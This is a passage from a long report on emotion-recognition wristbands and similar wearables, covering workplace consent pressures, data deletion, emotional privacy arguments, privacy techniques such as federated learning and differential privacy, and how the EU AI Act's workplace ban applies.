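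Some of the AI developers in the focus groups doubted that such fine choices were practical, since a single neural network may produce all the outputs and its makers may not understand how. That is a fair objection to removing one data stream from a finished model, but a weaker one to refusing an inference, because the wellness company can choose not to run its stress model on the data of someone who said no. The recording would still exist, so the colleague would have to trust the company not to run the model later.

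People accept much less when they are asked about each use of their data separately. Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if notices asked about each purpose separately and left the boxes unticked. People who wear sensors would probably agree more often, since website visitors gain little from such cookies. But the figure helps explain why companies like to use a single consent box for all purposes.

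Chowdhary and colleagues also asked about a stricter definition of consent, which is promoted by the American reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood and includes enthusiasm. Several participants thought enthusiasm was too much to expect. One did not trust Facebook but valued what it offered, and accepted its terms as a trade.

### Who is asking

An employer doesn't have to threaten anyone to get consent, because it sets salaries, decides on promotions and, in the United States, often provides health insurance. Participants in the focus groups said employers expect workers to agree. They worried about disappointing a manager or, as one put it, outing themselves as someone with concerns. One participant guessed that Amazon's warehouse workers had signed a form about wearing a wristband, and that the alternative was "well, then you won't work here".

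Not everyone saw the offer as coercive. One person thought it would be fine if everybody received it, and wrong only if the employer targeted individuals. Making the offer to everybody avoids singling people out at first, but their answers can later set them apart.

Suppose a company asks its 100 staff to wear an emotion-sensing wristband, and 20 of them have a health condition they would rather hide. If 72 of the 80 others accept but only ten of the 20 do, then ten of the 18 who refuse, or 56%, have a condition, compared with 20% of all staff. A manager who knows who refused can infer that they are more likely to have a condition, even though they never wore a sensor. If more of the healthy staff accepted, a refusal would reveal even more. The legal scholar Scott Peppet calls this process unravelling, because once people with good records start to disclose them, others who stay silent appear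 to have something to hide.

For a similar reason, one participant wanted to stop managers from finding out who had signed up. The $200 discount would make that difficult, since someone at the company has to apply it.

The discount also makes the sign-up rate a poor guide to how staff feel. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that MIT students readily gave away their friends' email addresses for a pizza, including students who said they cared about privacy. A small payment doesn't make a choice unfree, just as a salary doesn't make taking a job unfree. But if half the staff accept the wristband, the employer shouldn't conclude that half are comfortable with it.

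Insurers and schools can also put pressure on people to consent. When an insurer offers a discount to people who share their readings, everyone else in effect pays more, and people who can barely afford the premium are least able to turn the discount down. At school, a parent usually consents on behalf of the child who wears the device. If the device is as visible as the attention headbands in Jinhua, a child whose family refuses stands out.

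### Taking it back

After six months, the colleague asks the wellness company to delete everything. Deleting the recordings is fairly easy if the company knows where all the copies are. But by then the company has used them to train a model, and none of the numbers inside the model comes from the colleague's recordings alone. The surest way to remove the recordings' influence is to retrain the model without them, which few companies would do for one person.

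A company may delete a person's recordings but keep the model trained on them. This matters less to that person if the model was trained on thousands of people, because one person's data barely change it. But a personalised model describes how that person's body behaves when they report stress, so a company that keeps it has kept the most sensitive information.

Deleting the data also doesn't reverse decisions already based on it. If a high group average in March persuaded a director to break up the colleague's team, deleting the data in September won't bring the team back. Other colleagues may also notice the withdrawal and ask why someone stopped wearing the wristband in the middle of a reorganisation.

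One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study said that services ask for consent at the start but offer no clear way to revise it later. Others wanted to know how long an employer would keep the data, and suggested that people should be able to have it all erased when they leave the company.

### A careful study inside a company

In the Toyota study of office workers, Sakimura and colleagues obtained written consent from every participant after informing them about data handling, withdrawal and other matters. The laboratory's ethics committee approved the study. In their ethics statement, the researchers still warn that passive, continuous monitoring raises concerns about consent, and they name emotion-based advertising, behavioural nudging and surveillance as possible misuses.

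The study's weak points are its recruitment and its ethical review. The team recruited the participants internally and did not pay them for months of wearing two devices at work and answering prompts. The researchers explain that no institutional review board, the usual kind of committee for research on people, examined the study because the experiment was non-invasive. It was non-invasive in the medical sense, since nothing broke the skin, but the main risk of a mood record for an employee is that someone at work learns what is in it. The laboratory's own committee may have considered this risk as thoroughly as a review board would have, but it belongs to the volunteers' employer.

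Participants were unpaid, so they did not join under pressure from a financial incentive. But it is unclear why they put up with months of prompts, and loyalty to the laboratory or to the colleague who asked them is a plausible reason.

Even in a study this careful, participants aren't fully anonymous to their colleagues. The paper charts how often each participant reported feeling happy, nervous, sad or relaxed. It labels participants with letters but also gives their age band and sex, and only three people share each combination. Anyone at the laboratory who remembers who wore the wristbands could narrow each record down to three people.

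Five people did not take part in the second period, and the researchers used their data only to help choose the models' features. Dropping out is different from withdrawing consent, and nothing in the paper suggests that the five objected, but this is a small example of how people's data can keep shaping a system after they leave.

Welltory's customers had no review committee and no consent form for the specific study, but no employer was asking them to consent. The colleague is worse off than both groups because an employer is asking, the consent form gives little information, and nobody independent reviews what happens next.

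### Emotional privacy

Some critics argue that better consent procedures would not solve the problem and that people's emotional lives need separate protection. In IFOW's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), Emine Akar defines emotional privacy as a right to have one's emotional life protected from unwanted observation, interpretation or interference, including a right to remain emotionally opaque. Consent still matters a great deal under this definition, because observation that people want does not violate the right.

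Prégent's (2026) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Emotional privacy*, gives a more demanding account. People constantly read one another's feelings, and social life depends on it, so a friend who notices a sigh has done nothing wrong. Prégent wants to protect expressive discretion, the ability to manage how readable one's feelings are, for instance by staying calm with a client and complaining to a friend afterwards. People lose "actual" emotional privacy whenever a feeling slips out, but a moral right is violated only when they lose "standing" emotional privacy, which happens when they can no longer manage what others can read.

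The philosopher Jesper Ryberg, objecting to similar arguments about security cameras, asked why it is wrong for a camera to watch the street if people may do so from their windows. By the same reasoning, emotion recognition might only do better what people already do. Prégent replies that a person reads someone's face tentatively and in a shared situation, where the other person can respond, for example by saying that they are tired, not angry. Software treats the same expression as data for a diagnosis, and does so systematically and in one direction. Small technical improvements can together produce a new practice, as when mobile phones became pocket computers on which calls are a minor feature.

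This argument fits wristbands imperfectly. Prégent writes mainly about expressions, such as a smile or a frown, which people partly control. People don't express themselves through their pulse, so a sensor that could read feelings from it would leave the wearer no discretion at all, which strengthens the argument. But the thesis deliberately concerns "fully functional" systems, and wristbands are far from that. A model that does little better than chance doesn't reveal anyone's feelings, but it does harm when managers believe its output.

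If Prégent is right, an individual's consent is also less decisive than it seems, because some of the interests at stake are shared. Expressive discretion helps people present themselves as they wish and play different roles, and it also helps groups get along. When most of an office accepts the wristband, the people who refuse lose some of their opacity too, as the 18 in the example did. This is the best argument for prohibiting some uses even when people consent to them. The law already treats some protections this way. For example, workers can't waive the requirement for a fire exit, partly because their colleagues need it too.

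Most American calls for a ban have rested instead on the claim that the technology doesn't work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) traces them to 2019, when the AI Now Institute described affect recognition as resting on "markedly shaky foundations". The Center for AI and Digital Policy has since recommended an outright ban on sentiment detection, and in 2023 Senator Ron Wyden called emotion detection "bunk science". These objections will weaken if the models improve, unlike that of Prégent (2026), who argues that greater accuracy doesn't straightforwardly justify using emotion recognition and may in some contexts be a reason for restraint.

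### Would a ban be paternalistic?

One objection to a ban is that it treats adults as unable to decide for themselves. Someone who understands what a wristband does and wants its stress alerts should be able to have them. A ban might also block useful care. *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviews 43 articles and lists the benefits that supporters claim, including better-tailored healthcare, help for autistic children in recognising emotions, and safer driving. It concludes that the ethical problems may be insurmountable. It also reports that when researchers tried out a "smart mirror" for emotion recognition, health professionals worried about its narrow range of emotions and children's discomfort.

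Some related devices have more convincing benefits than emotion estimates do. Empatica, which Rosalind Picard co-founded, sells a wristband that detects certain epileptic seizures from skin conductance and movement and alerts a caregiver. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2018. The wristband doesn't estimate emotions, but a ban based on sensor type could easily cover it.

Paternalism is a strong objection to a rule that stops people from using emotion recognition on themselves. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that stops employers from seeing the results, because the colleague could still buy a watch and read their own stress score. They would lose only the chance to trade their data for $200. That is a real loss for someone who wants the money and doesn't mind being monitored. But the rule would also protect the 18 who refused, so it would not exist only for that person's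 own good.

An employer can also offer the benefit without collecting the data. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study suggested giving each worker $500 to spend on health technology or a gym membership, without finding out how they used it.

Healthcare is a harder case because patients with depression may want their clinic to see mood estimates, even though the clinic also has power over them. Prégent accepts that some uses may be warranted, and describes emotional privacy as a right that other considerations can outweigh. Lawmakers who follow this reasoning would do best to prohibit particular uses in particular relationships, such as employers judging their staff, rather than the sensors themselves.

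### Asking more often

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve consent for the uses that remain. One is to ask people for consent, or at least inform them, at the moment of use. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (*Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, 2026) support tools that ask for consent proactively and signal when they are recording sensitive data. Wei and colleagues recommend a permanent indicator that shows when an AI system has access to bodily signals and when it uses them to shape its replies. They also want a mode that turns off sensing but keeps the rest of the service, and a log that outsiders can check.

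Asking people for consent each time would soon become unbearable. An app that decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion, as the walking app HeartSteps does, would ask 1,825 times a year. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study said that people in Europe get tired of cookie notices and end up agreeing or disagreeing to everything. Prompts tied to emotions would also ask people to decide just when they are upset. An indicator light seems better because it doesn't demand an answer, but it can't show what the company will do with the data next year.

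Dynamic consent, which Jane Kaye and colleagues proposed for medical research, lets participants make and change their choices over time, using a website or app that shows which studies want their data. In *AnnoSense*, Singh and colleagues found many people reluctant to share emotional information. They cite dynamic consent and suggest letting participants review and delete their data.

Under dynamic consent, the wellness company would have to ask the wristband's wearer again before using old recordings for a new inference. This would make consent much better informed and more specific, and withdrawal somewhat easier. The Toyota study suggests that emotion models need regular updates, so a company that needs fresh mood reports for an update could also ask whether the wearer still wants to take part. But dynamic consent relies on the company to admit that a use is new, and it gives the colleague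 no more freedom to refuse an employer.

*Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, by Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, offers 12 guidelines for the people who design these systems, three of which concern consent. People should opt in before any measurement, be able to describe in their own words what they are consenting to, and be able to refuse without losing access to important opportunities. Hernandez led the MIT call-centre study and Picard co-wrote the guidelines, so they come from within the field.

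The second guideline is the most useful of the three because it is easy to test. The wellness company could ask ten employees to explain what will happen to their pulse data, and rewrite the form if they can't. On the third, Hernandez and colleagues concede that equal power is hard to guarantee in settings such as hiring and exams.

Maciej Behnke and colleagues have published a checklist for research with wearables. It covers 33 risks, and 26 members of ethics committees and other researchers rated the guidance positively. Checklists like this help people who already want to behave well. A university ethics committee can require researchers to use one, but a wellness company has no such committee to satisfy.

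### Letting someone else negotiate

Unions can address the imbalance of power that individual consent leaves in place. NBA players have probably the best-known agreement on wearables. Under their 2017 contract, teams may ask players to wear approved devices in practice but not in games, and players can decline or stop at any time. Teams may use the data for health, performance and tactics, but not in contract negotiations, and a team that breaks this rule can be fined up to $250,000. The contract covers the specificity and voluntariness of consent, and part of its withdrawal, in a way that no individual player could have secured.

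NBA players are rich and hard to replace, but less powerful workers have also had some success. In 2018, public employees in West Virginia faced higher insurance costs unless they earned points in a wellness app that tracked their activity. Teachers made the requirement one of their grievances before a statewide strike, and the state dropped it.

One of Chowdhary and colleagues' participants mentioned European works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's employees, as a barrier against data misuse. But collective consent has limits. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Because a union may also trade privacy for higher pay, and a majority can accept a device that a minority has good reason to fear, members would still need an individual right to refuse.

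A last proposal is a legal duty to handle the data in the wearer's interest. Chowdhary and colleagues discuss making employers "information fiduciaries" for their staff, with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised the same idea for online platforms, because company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the data. An employer that promised to handle mood records in its staff's interest would face much the same conflict.

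Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence's proposal for independent data trusts avoids that conflict. People would pool their rights over their data and appoint trustees to negotiate for them. They could choose between trusts with different policies. The wristband's recordings would go to the trust, and the wellness company would have to apply to the trust for each use.

Independent custodians can disappoint people too. UK Biobank, a research charity, holds health data on half a million volunteers, including a week of wrist movement recordings from about 100,000 of them. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that it had given firms serving the insurance industry access to data, despite earlier assurances that insurers would not get any. UK Biobank replied that the assurances concerned identifiable data, and that it had shared only anonymised data for health research. A trust for emotion data could avoid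 a similar dispute by telling its members about each planned release and giving them time to opt out.

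## Technical ways to limit misuse

UK Biobank defended itself by saying it had shared only anonymised data. Anonymising a record usually means deleting the name, address and date of birth. This protects wearable data less than it seems to, because the shape of someone's pulse or the way they move their wrist can be enough to identify them. Companies that want to protect wearers therefore have to limit what data leaves the watch, what that data reveals, or who can use it.

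### How well a pulse identifies its owner

To re-identify someone, an attacker needs the anonymous recordings and a short recording with a name attached, perhaps from a leaked fitness account or a wristband that an employer issued. Software learns the named person's patterns and searches the anonymous recordings for the best match.

Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, reviewed 72 studies on identifying people from wearable data. They found that software typically identified 86% to 100% of people correctly, in some cases from a few seconds of data. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, cite a study, co-written by Kumar, that identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist movement data.

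Pulse data can also identify a wearer. In *Know Me by My Pulse* (Shao, Liang and colleagues, 2025), 26 volunteers wore a research watch while resting, walking and talking. A neural network identified the wearer correctly 88% of the time from four seconds of pulse data, using only 25 readings a second. In *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that movement and changes in the body over time make identification from a watch less reliable.

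Choosing among 26 known people is also easier than finding a stranger in a large database. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case with electrocardiograms from 109 people, some of whom were unknown to the attacker. The attacker's software identified people with 85% accuracy but mistook 15.6% of the unknown people for known ones.

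The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. Shao and colleagues' system can be set so that it wrongly accepts 2.76% of strangers and wrongly rejects the true wearer equally often. If that rate held in a database of a million people, a four-second pulse recording would match about 27,600 strangers. In an office of 100 staff it would match about three colleagues, and a longer recording or the person's age and sex would probably be enough to distinguish the wearer from them. Anonymisation is therefore weakest against an employer, who already knows who the candidates are.

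### Keeping the estimate on the device

On-device inference runs every step, from the raw pulse to the emotion estimate, on the watch or phone, so the company doesn't need to receive recordings that it could leak, sell or hand to the police. *Synheart Emotion* describes software that does this. It calculates five features from two minutes of heartbeats and labels the result "baseline", "stress" or "amusement". Developers at the company that makes the software tested it on an Apple Watch paired with an iPhone. Each estimate took about 4.5 milliseconds and used about 95 microjoules. One estimate a minute would use about 0.14 joules a day, a tiny share of a watch's battery.

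On the WESAD laboratory data, the wrist-only model that the company deployed reached 74.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.623, compared with 0.826 for a version that also used chest sensors. The gap comes from leaving out the chest sensors, so running the model on a cloud server with the same wrist signal would not close it. A much larger neural network scored only 0.509 on the wrist data, so moving the work to a bigger computer would not have improved the result.

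Accuracy will probably be below 74.5% for new customers. The developers randomly split overlapping windows of data from 12 people into training and test sets, so the model was tested on people whose data it had been trained on, and in many cases on some of the same heartbeats. In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) found that accuracy with WESAD's chest sensors was on average 27.77 percentage points higher when the training data included the test person. Each volunteer attended only one session, so part of that gain may come from training on data from the same session rather than the same person.

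On-device inference protects the sensor recording, but the emotion estimate may still leave the phone. Synheart's software passes each label, with a confidence score, to the app that uses it. If the app's developer is careless or wants to profit from the data, the app could upload a label such as "stress" in a few bytes. The company could also start collecting recordings after a software update. Synheart encrypts data on the phone, which helps if the phone is stolen but not if its owner is forced to unlock it.

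### Training without pooling the recordings

Someone still has to train the model, which normally means gathering many people's data in one place. Federated learning avoids this. A server sends the current model to every watch, each watch adjusts it using its own data, and the watches return only the adjusted weights. The server then averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k^t$$

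Here $w_k^t$ is the set of weights from watch $k$ in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that watch, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ watches. If one watch returns a weight of 0.9 after training on 300 examples and another returns 0.5 after training on 100, the new weight is 0.8. The server sends the new model to the watches and the cycle repeats.

In *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning*, Vincent, Jarwar and colleagues (2026) tested federated learning on six Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), with one acting as the server and five holding the data. The model used heart rate variability to classify whether people watching film clips felt pleasant or unpleasant emotions. Federated training scored 53.99% on one dataset, against 53.17% for pooled training. On another it scored 55.04% against 57.76%, and on a third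 both scored about 51%.

Federated training reduced accuracy only slightly, but the model's accuracy was already low. A coin toss would score 50%, and on the third dataset a program that always answered "pleasant" would score 58%. In *FedMultiEmo*, Gül, Nadig and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result for use in cars. Their system combined data on faces and bodily signals and reached 87% accuracy, the same as when trained on pooled data.

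The weights can still reveal information about the people whose data was used to train them. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) describes an attack that inferred speakers' gender from federated speech-emotion training. Secure aggregation hides each watch's weights from the server. Pairs of watches agree on random numbers, which one adds to its weights and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, so the server learns only the sum.

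A finished model can still reveal whose data trained it. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether an attacker who can only query a model could tell whose heart recordings had helped train it. The risk was highest for small groups or groups from a single institution, and much lower for large, varied ones. The non-participants' recordings came from other datasets, so the attack may partly have recognised the recording equipment. Still, people in one employer's wellness scheme are the kind of small group most at risk, and a model trained on their data could show a manager who had signed up.

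### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any result can reveal about one person, by adding enough randomness that the result would be almost as likely without that person's data. Formally, a method $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results $S$:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

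An $\varepsilon$ of 0 means the results reveal nothing about the person, while an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without it. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST under which values up to 1 count as strong protection.

The oldest method of this kind is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. Suppose a company wants to know how many wearers are stressed at three o'clock. Each watch sends its true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. If 10% of wearers are stressed, the share of "yes" reports is:

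$$0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.30$$

The company knows how often the answers are flipped, so it can work backwards:

$$\frac{0.30-0.25}{0.75-0.25} = 0.10$$

With 10,000 watches, this estimate would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. But a single "yes" is weak evidence that its sender is stressed, since only a quarter of the wearers who send "yes" are. A stressed wearer is three times as likely as a calm one to send "yes", so the privacy loss of one report is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

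Continuous collection weakens the protection because the privacy losses add up. Sixteen reports a day can bring the total loss to as much as 16 × 1.1, or about 17.6. If someone is stressed all day and 12 of the 16 reports are "yes", the odds that they are stressed go from 9 to 1 against to 729 to 1 in favour, because each "yes" triples the odds and each "no" divides them by three. If their stress came and went, the company would remain uncertain about each hour but would still get a good idea of how stressful the day was.

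The company could keep the privacy loss for the whole day at 1.1 by adding more noise to each report. Each watch would then send the true answer only 51.7% of the time, and the company would need about 2.5 million watches to match the precision it had with 10,000. It could instead ask each watch for one report a day, which would need fewer watches, but the loss would still add up to about 33 over a month.

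In 2017, Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined how Apple used differential privacy on Mac computers. They found that the privacy loss was 1 or 2 for each item sent, but that the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day. Apple disputed their analysis.

Engineers can also limit how much each person's data changes a model's weights during training, then add random noise. *Balancing Between Privacy and Utility for Affect Recognition Using Multitask Learning* (Benouis, Andre and Can, 2024) applies this to a network that learned to recognise both stress and who was wearing the sensor. It uses two datasets, WESAD and VERBIO, the second of which has recordings of 55 people giving speeches. The table shows the accuracy for each task.

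| Training method | Stress, WESAD | Identity, WESAD | Stress, VERBIO | Identity, VERBIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 99.9% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Federated | 95.6% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 88.9% |
| Federated with noise | 90.0% | 47.0% | 90.9% | 38.5% |

The noise cut identification by about half and lowered stress accuracy by three to six points, but identification accuracy was still 47%, seven times what guessing among WESAD's 15 volunteers would achieve. The noise targeted the part of the network that identifies people, so an attacker who trained a new identification layer on the rest might do better. The $\varepsilon$ was 15, which allows a result to be over three million times as likely with a person's data as without, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. The stress figures also come from people whose data the model had trained on.

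Stronger privacy guarantees, which correspond to lower values of $\varepsilon$, make models less accurate. In *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026), which predicts heart disease rather than emotion, the F1 score fell from 0.84 without noise to 0.78 at an $\varepsilon$ of 13.4 and 0.65 at 6.6. *GraMFedDHAR* (2025) reports that software for recognising exercises from movement performed very poorly at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 but made only a few errors at 1. Emotion models would probably lose more accuracy than either, because their signals are already faint and noise easily hides them.

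A company can also use noise to produce artificial data that it can share. In *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024) trained a network, optionally with differential privacy, to generate smartwatch readings of stressful moments. Other developers could train models on these readings without seeing the originals.

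### Filtering out the mood

Someone who gives a running app their heart rate may not want it to learn their mood. A filter on the watch can alter the signal before the app receives it. *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences* (2018), which lists mood among the things apps can learn from raw sensor data, describes how to train one. One network transforms the signal, and another tries to extract both the useful and the private information from the result. Training adjusts the first network until the useful information survives and the private information doesn't. A typical objective for the filter $g$ is:

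$$\min_g \; L_{\text{useful}}(g(x)) - \lambda\, L_{\text{private}}(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the signal, each $L$ is the error in recovering that kind of information, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

Filters have done well at hiding identity. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy and Utility Preserving Sensor-Data Transformations*, cut re-identification from movement data to the level of a random guess while activity recognition stayed about as accurate. *NeuroPriv* (2026) filters brain signals from wearable headsets. Its filter reduced the accuracy of identification, averaged over people, from 0.692 to 0.206, while accuracy on the intended task barely changed, from 0.788 to 0.781. Random guessing would score 0.028 on identification, so the filtered signals still contained a good deal of identifying information. A filter may also work only against the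 software used to train it, so an attacker who trains new software on the filtered signals might still identify people.

Compressing a signal can leave private information in it. In *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned pulse and heart recordings into compact summaries that they call privacy-preserving, because other software can use them without the raw signal. But they also used the summaries to predict age, gender and high blood pressure, and to reconstruct approximate waveforms. They trained the network to give recordings from the same person similar summaries, which could help an attacker identify people.

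None of these filters was designed to hide emotion in a watch's pulse data while keeping heart rate, which is harder because heart rate can itself reveal emotion. In the Toyota study, automatic feature selection kept heart rate and dropped RMSSD, a measure of the variation between beats. A filter that smoothed out this variation but still passed on the heart rate for every minute would have removed a feature that the model didn't use.

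A cruder filter would probably work better. The watch could share heart rate with the running app only during a run, plus one resting value a day. The app would then never receive the office worker's ten o'clock spike. This would limit health features, since software that looks for irregular heartbeats needs the timing of each beat.

### Access controls and logs

Some data will have to leave the watch, for instance when a patient wants a doctor to see them. Access controls set who can open which data, for what purpose and for how long, and a log records each time someone opens them. Together they deter a curious employee from looking up a colleague's stress score and let an investigator find out who looked. They offer much less protection against a company whose management has approved the use, especially if the company also keeps the log.

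Nebeker and colleagues want researchers to put raw recordings in controlled repositories, combine readings on the device where possible, and bind data users to agreements that forbid re-identification. They acknowledge that most such agreements have no means of enforcement. Default settings matter too, but experts disagree about them. At a workshop on virtual and augmented reality described in *The Missing Link of XR* (Pai, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2026), some of the 27 researchers thought that sharing bodily signals by default was necessary for spontaneous empathy between users, while others thought it an unacceptable risk.

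Showing a manager only group averages, as the wellness company promised, can still reveal an individual's score. Suppose a team of ten has an average stress score of 42, and after one person leaves the scheme, the other nine average 40. If the nine scores haven't changed, the manager can work out that the person who left scored 10 × 42 − 9 × 40 = 60. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because both groups may be large enough. Adding noise to the averages does, and so does refusing to report averages for groups that differ by only one or two people.

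### Acting on the wearer without seeing the data

All these safeguards limit what other people learn about the wearer, but not what the software does to the wearer. Suppose a snack company's app keeps every reading and estimate on the phone. The company sends each phone the same ten adverts in the morning, and the app shows one when it estimates that the wearer feels low. The wearer still gets the advert at the worst moment, even though no mood data leave the device. The closed loop can also run on the phone, learning from each purchase when adverts lead to sales. With federated learning, the company could improve the timing across millions of customers without seeing any pulse recordings.

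The app's response can also reveal the emotion estimate. If the app shows the advert only at flagged moments, anyone who sees an order placed through it knows that the software flagged the buyer. With the 70% model from the workplace example, this raises the chance that the buyer was stressed from 10% to about 21%. One order reveals little, but a regular customer's orders reveal more.

Phone makers could limit misuse by refusing to pass emotion estimates to apps that show adverts. But apps with access to heart rate could calculate their own estimates, so the restriction would have to cover heart rate too. Phones could also keep a log showing the wearer which app had used an estimate just before a prompt appeared, though the connection is easy to miss among dozens of notifications.

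Outside auditors could test, without seeing any customer's data, whether an app times adverts and prompts to the wearer's emotional state. They could feed the app recorded pulse signals, calm on half of a set of test phones and agitated on the other half, and compare the adverts and prompts that appeared. A difference larger than chance would show that the app was responding to the wearer's state. Device makers would have to cooperate, because a watch normally accepts a pulse only from its own sensor.

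## What the law forbids, permits and leaves unclear

An employer in the European Union may not use a wristband to find out which employees are stressed, even if all of them have agreed to it, but in most of the United States this is legal. Neither the EU nor the US has a general ban on adverts timed to a person's mood, and in both the rules depend largely on whether a stress score counts as health data.

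### The European ban at work and in education

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban.

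The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) gives the fullest official interpretation of the EU AI Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

According to the Commission, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly as data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include heartbeats and electrocardiograms. Skin conductance is plainly a physiological characteristic too, although the Commission does not list it.

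The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not cover written text. An employer may therefore run software over what employees write, including mood entries typed into an app, but software that analyses how they type would breach the ban. This distinction is odd, because a day of mood entries predicted feelings better than all the sensors did in the Korean student data.

The definition of biometric data is also open to dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that, under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. That law, which governs data protection in the EU, counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. A court that followed the recital could exempt many emotion recognition systems. Wristbands might still be covered, because software can often identify a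 person from a few seconds of their pulse.

The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include shops, vehicles and virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The Dutch data protection authority includes people working from home.

The wellness company that offered a free wristband to the office worker's colleague would face legal trouble in the EU. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for consent, so ticking the box wouldn't make the scheme legal. Sending the employer only group averages probably wouldn't help either, because the software must first estimate each person's stress. The Commission exempts crowd monitoring that gauges the general noise and mood of a place only if it doesn't infer individuals' emotions.

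The Commission allows one workplace use that isn't medical or safety-related. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results don't reach the people responsible for human resources and don't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. That condition would be hard to meet in a small company, where the trainer may also be the manager.

The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software that also rates the speakers' moods. It also points out that the article mentions emotions but not intentions, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes both. An employer might therefore argue that software predicting who is about to resign is allowed. The Dutch authority, however, reads the ban as covering intentions too.

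### Why fatigue is outside the ban and stress is not

A wristband that warns a lorry driver about drowsiness does not need the safety exception. Recital 18 of the Act counts happiness, anger and shame among the emotions it covers, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, including the fatigue of professional pilots and drivers. Headgear that estimates how close a mine driver is to falling asleep would therefore fall outside the ban. The ban would cover the wristbands that gauged Beijing bus drivers' anxiety, so an EU bus company that wanted to use them would have to show that they met the exception.

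The European Commission interprets that exception narrowly. Medical use means therapeutic use of CE-marked medical devices. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify. Wellbeing is also too general a purpose to qualify. The Commission states that employers may not monitor general stress levels on health or safety grounds, and that systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work remain prohibited. The ban exists because employees are in a weak position to refuse.

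The Commission allows an employer to measure anxiety or stress when these create a specific danger, for instance when people work with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer must show that no less intrusive method would work, limit who is monitored and for how long, and not use the readings to judge performance. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first.

A crane operator's employer might pass this test, but an accountancy firm would not. Accuracy should also matter, because an employer would struggle to show that a wristband is strictly necessary for safety if four out of five of its stress flags are false, as in the workplace example.

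A manufacturer could try to avoid the ban by calling its stress score "strain" or "readiness" and arguing that it measures a physical state, like fatigue. The argument has some merit, because Garmin's score tracked physical activation much better than felt stress, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the line between emotion and fatigue as thin. But the Commission discusses stress monitoring as a use that the exception does not cover, which makes sense only if the ban applies to it. The Commission also warns companies not to evade the ban by talking about "attitudes" instead of emotions. A court would probably look at whether the employer uses the score to manage fatigue, for example by deciding when a crane driver takes a break, or to show a manager who is coping badly.

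Member states may protect workers further than the AI Act does. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026, bars digital labour platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data on the emotional or psychological state of the people who work through them, whatever the source of the data. It therefore protects food couriers from software that reads moods in chat messages, a protection the AI Act does not give office workers.

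### Customers and the threshold of significant harm

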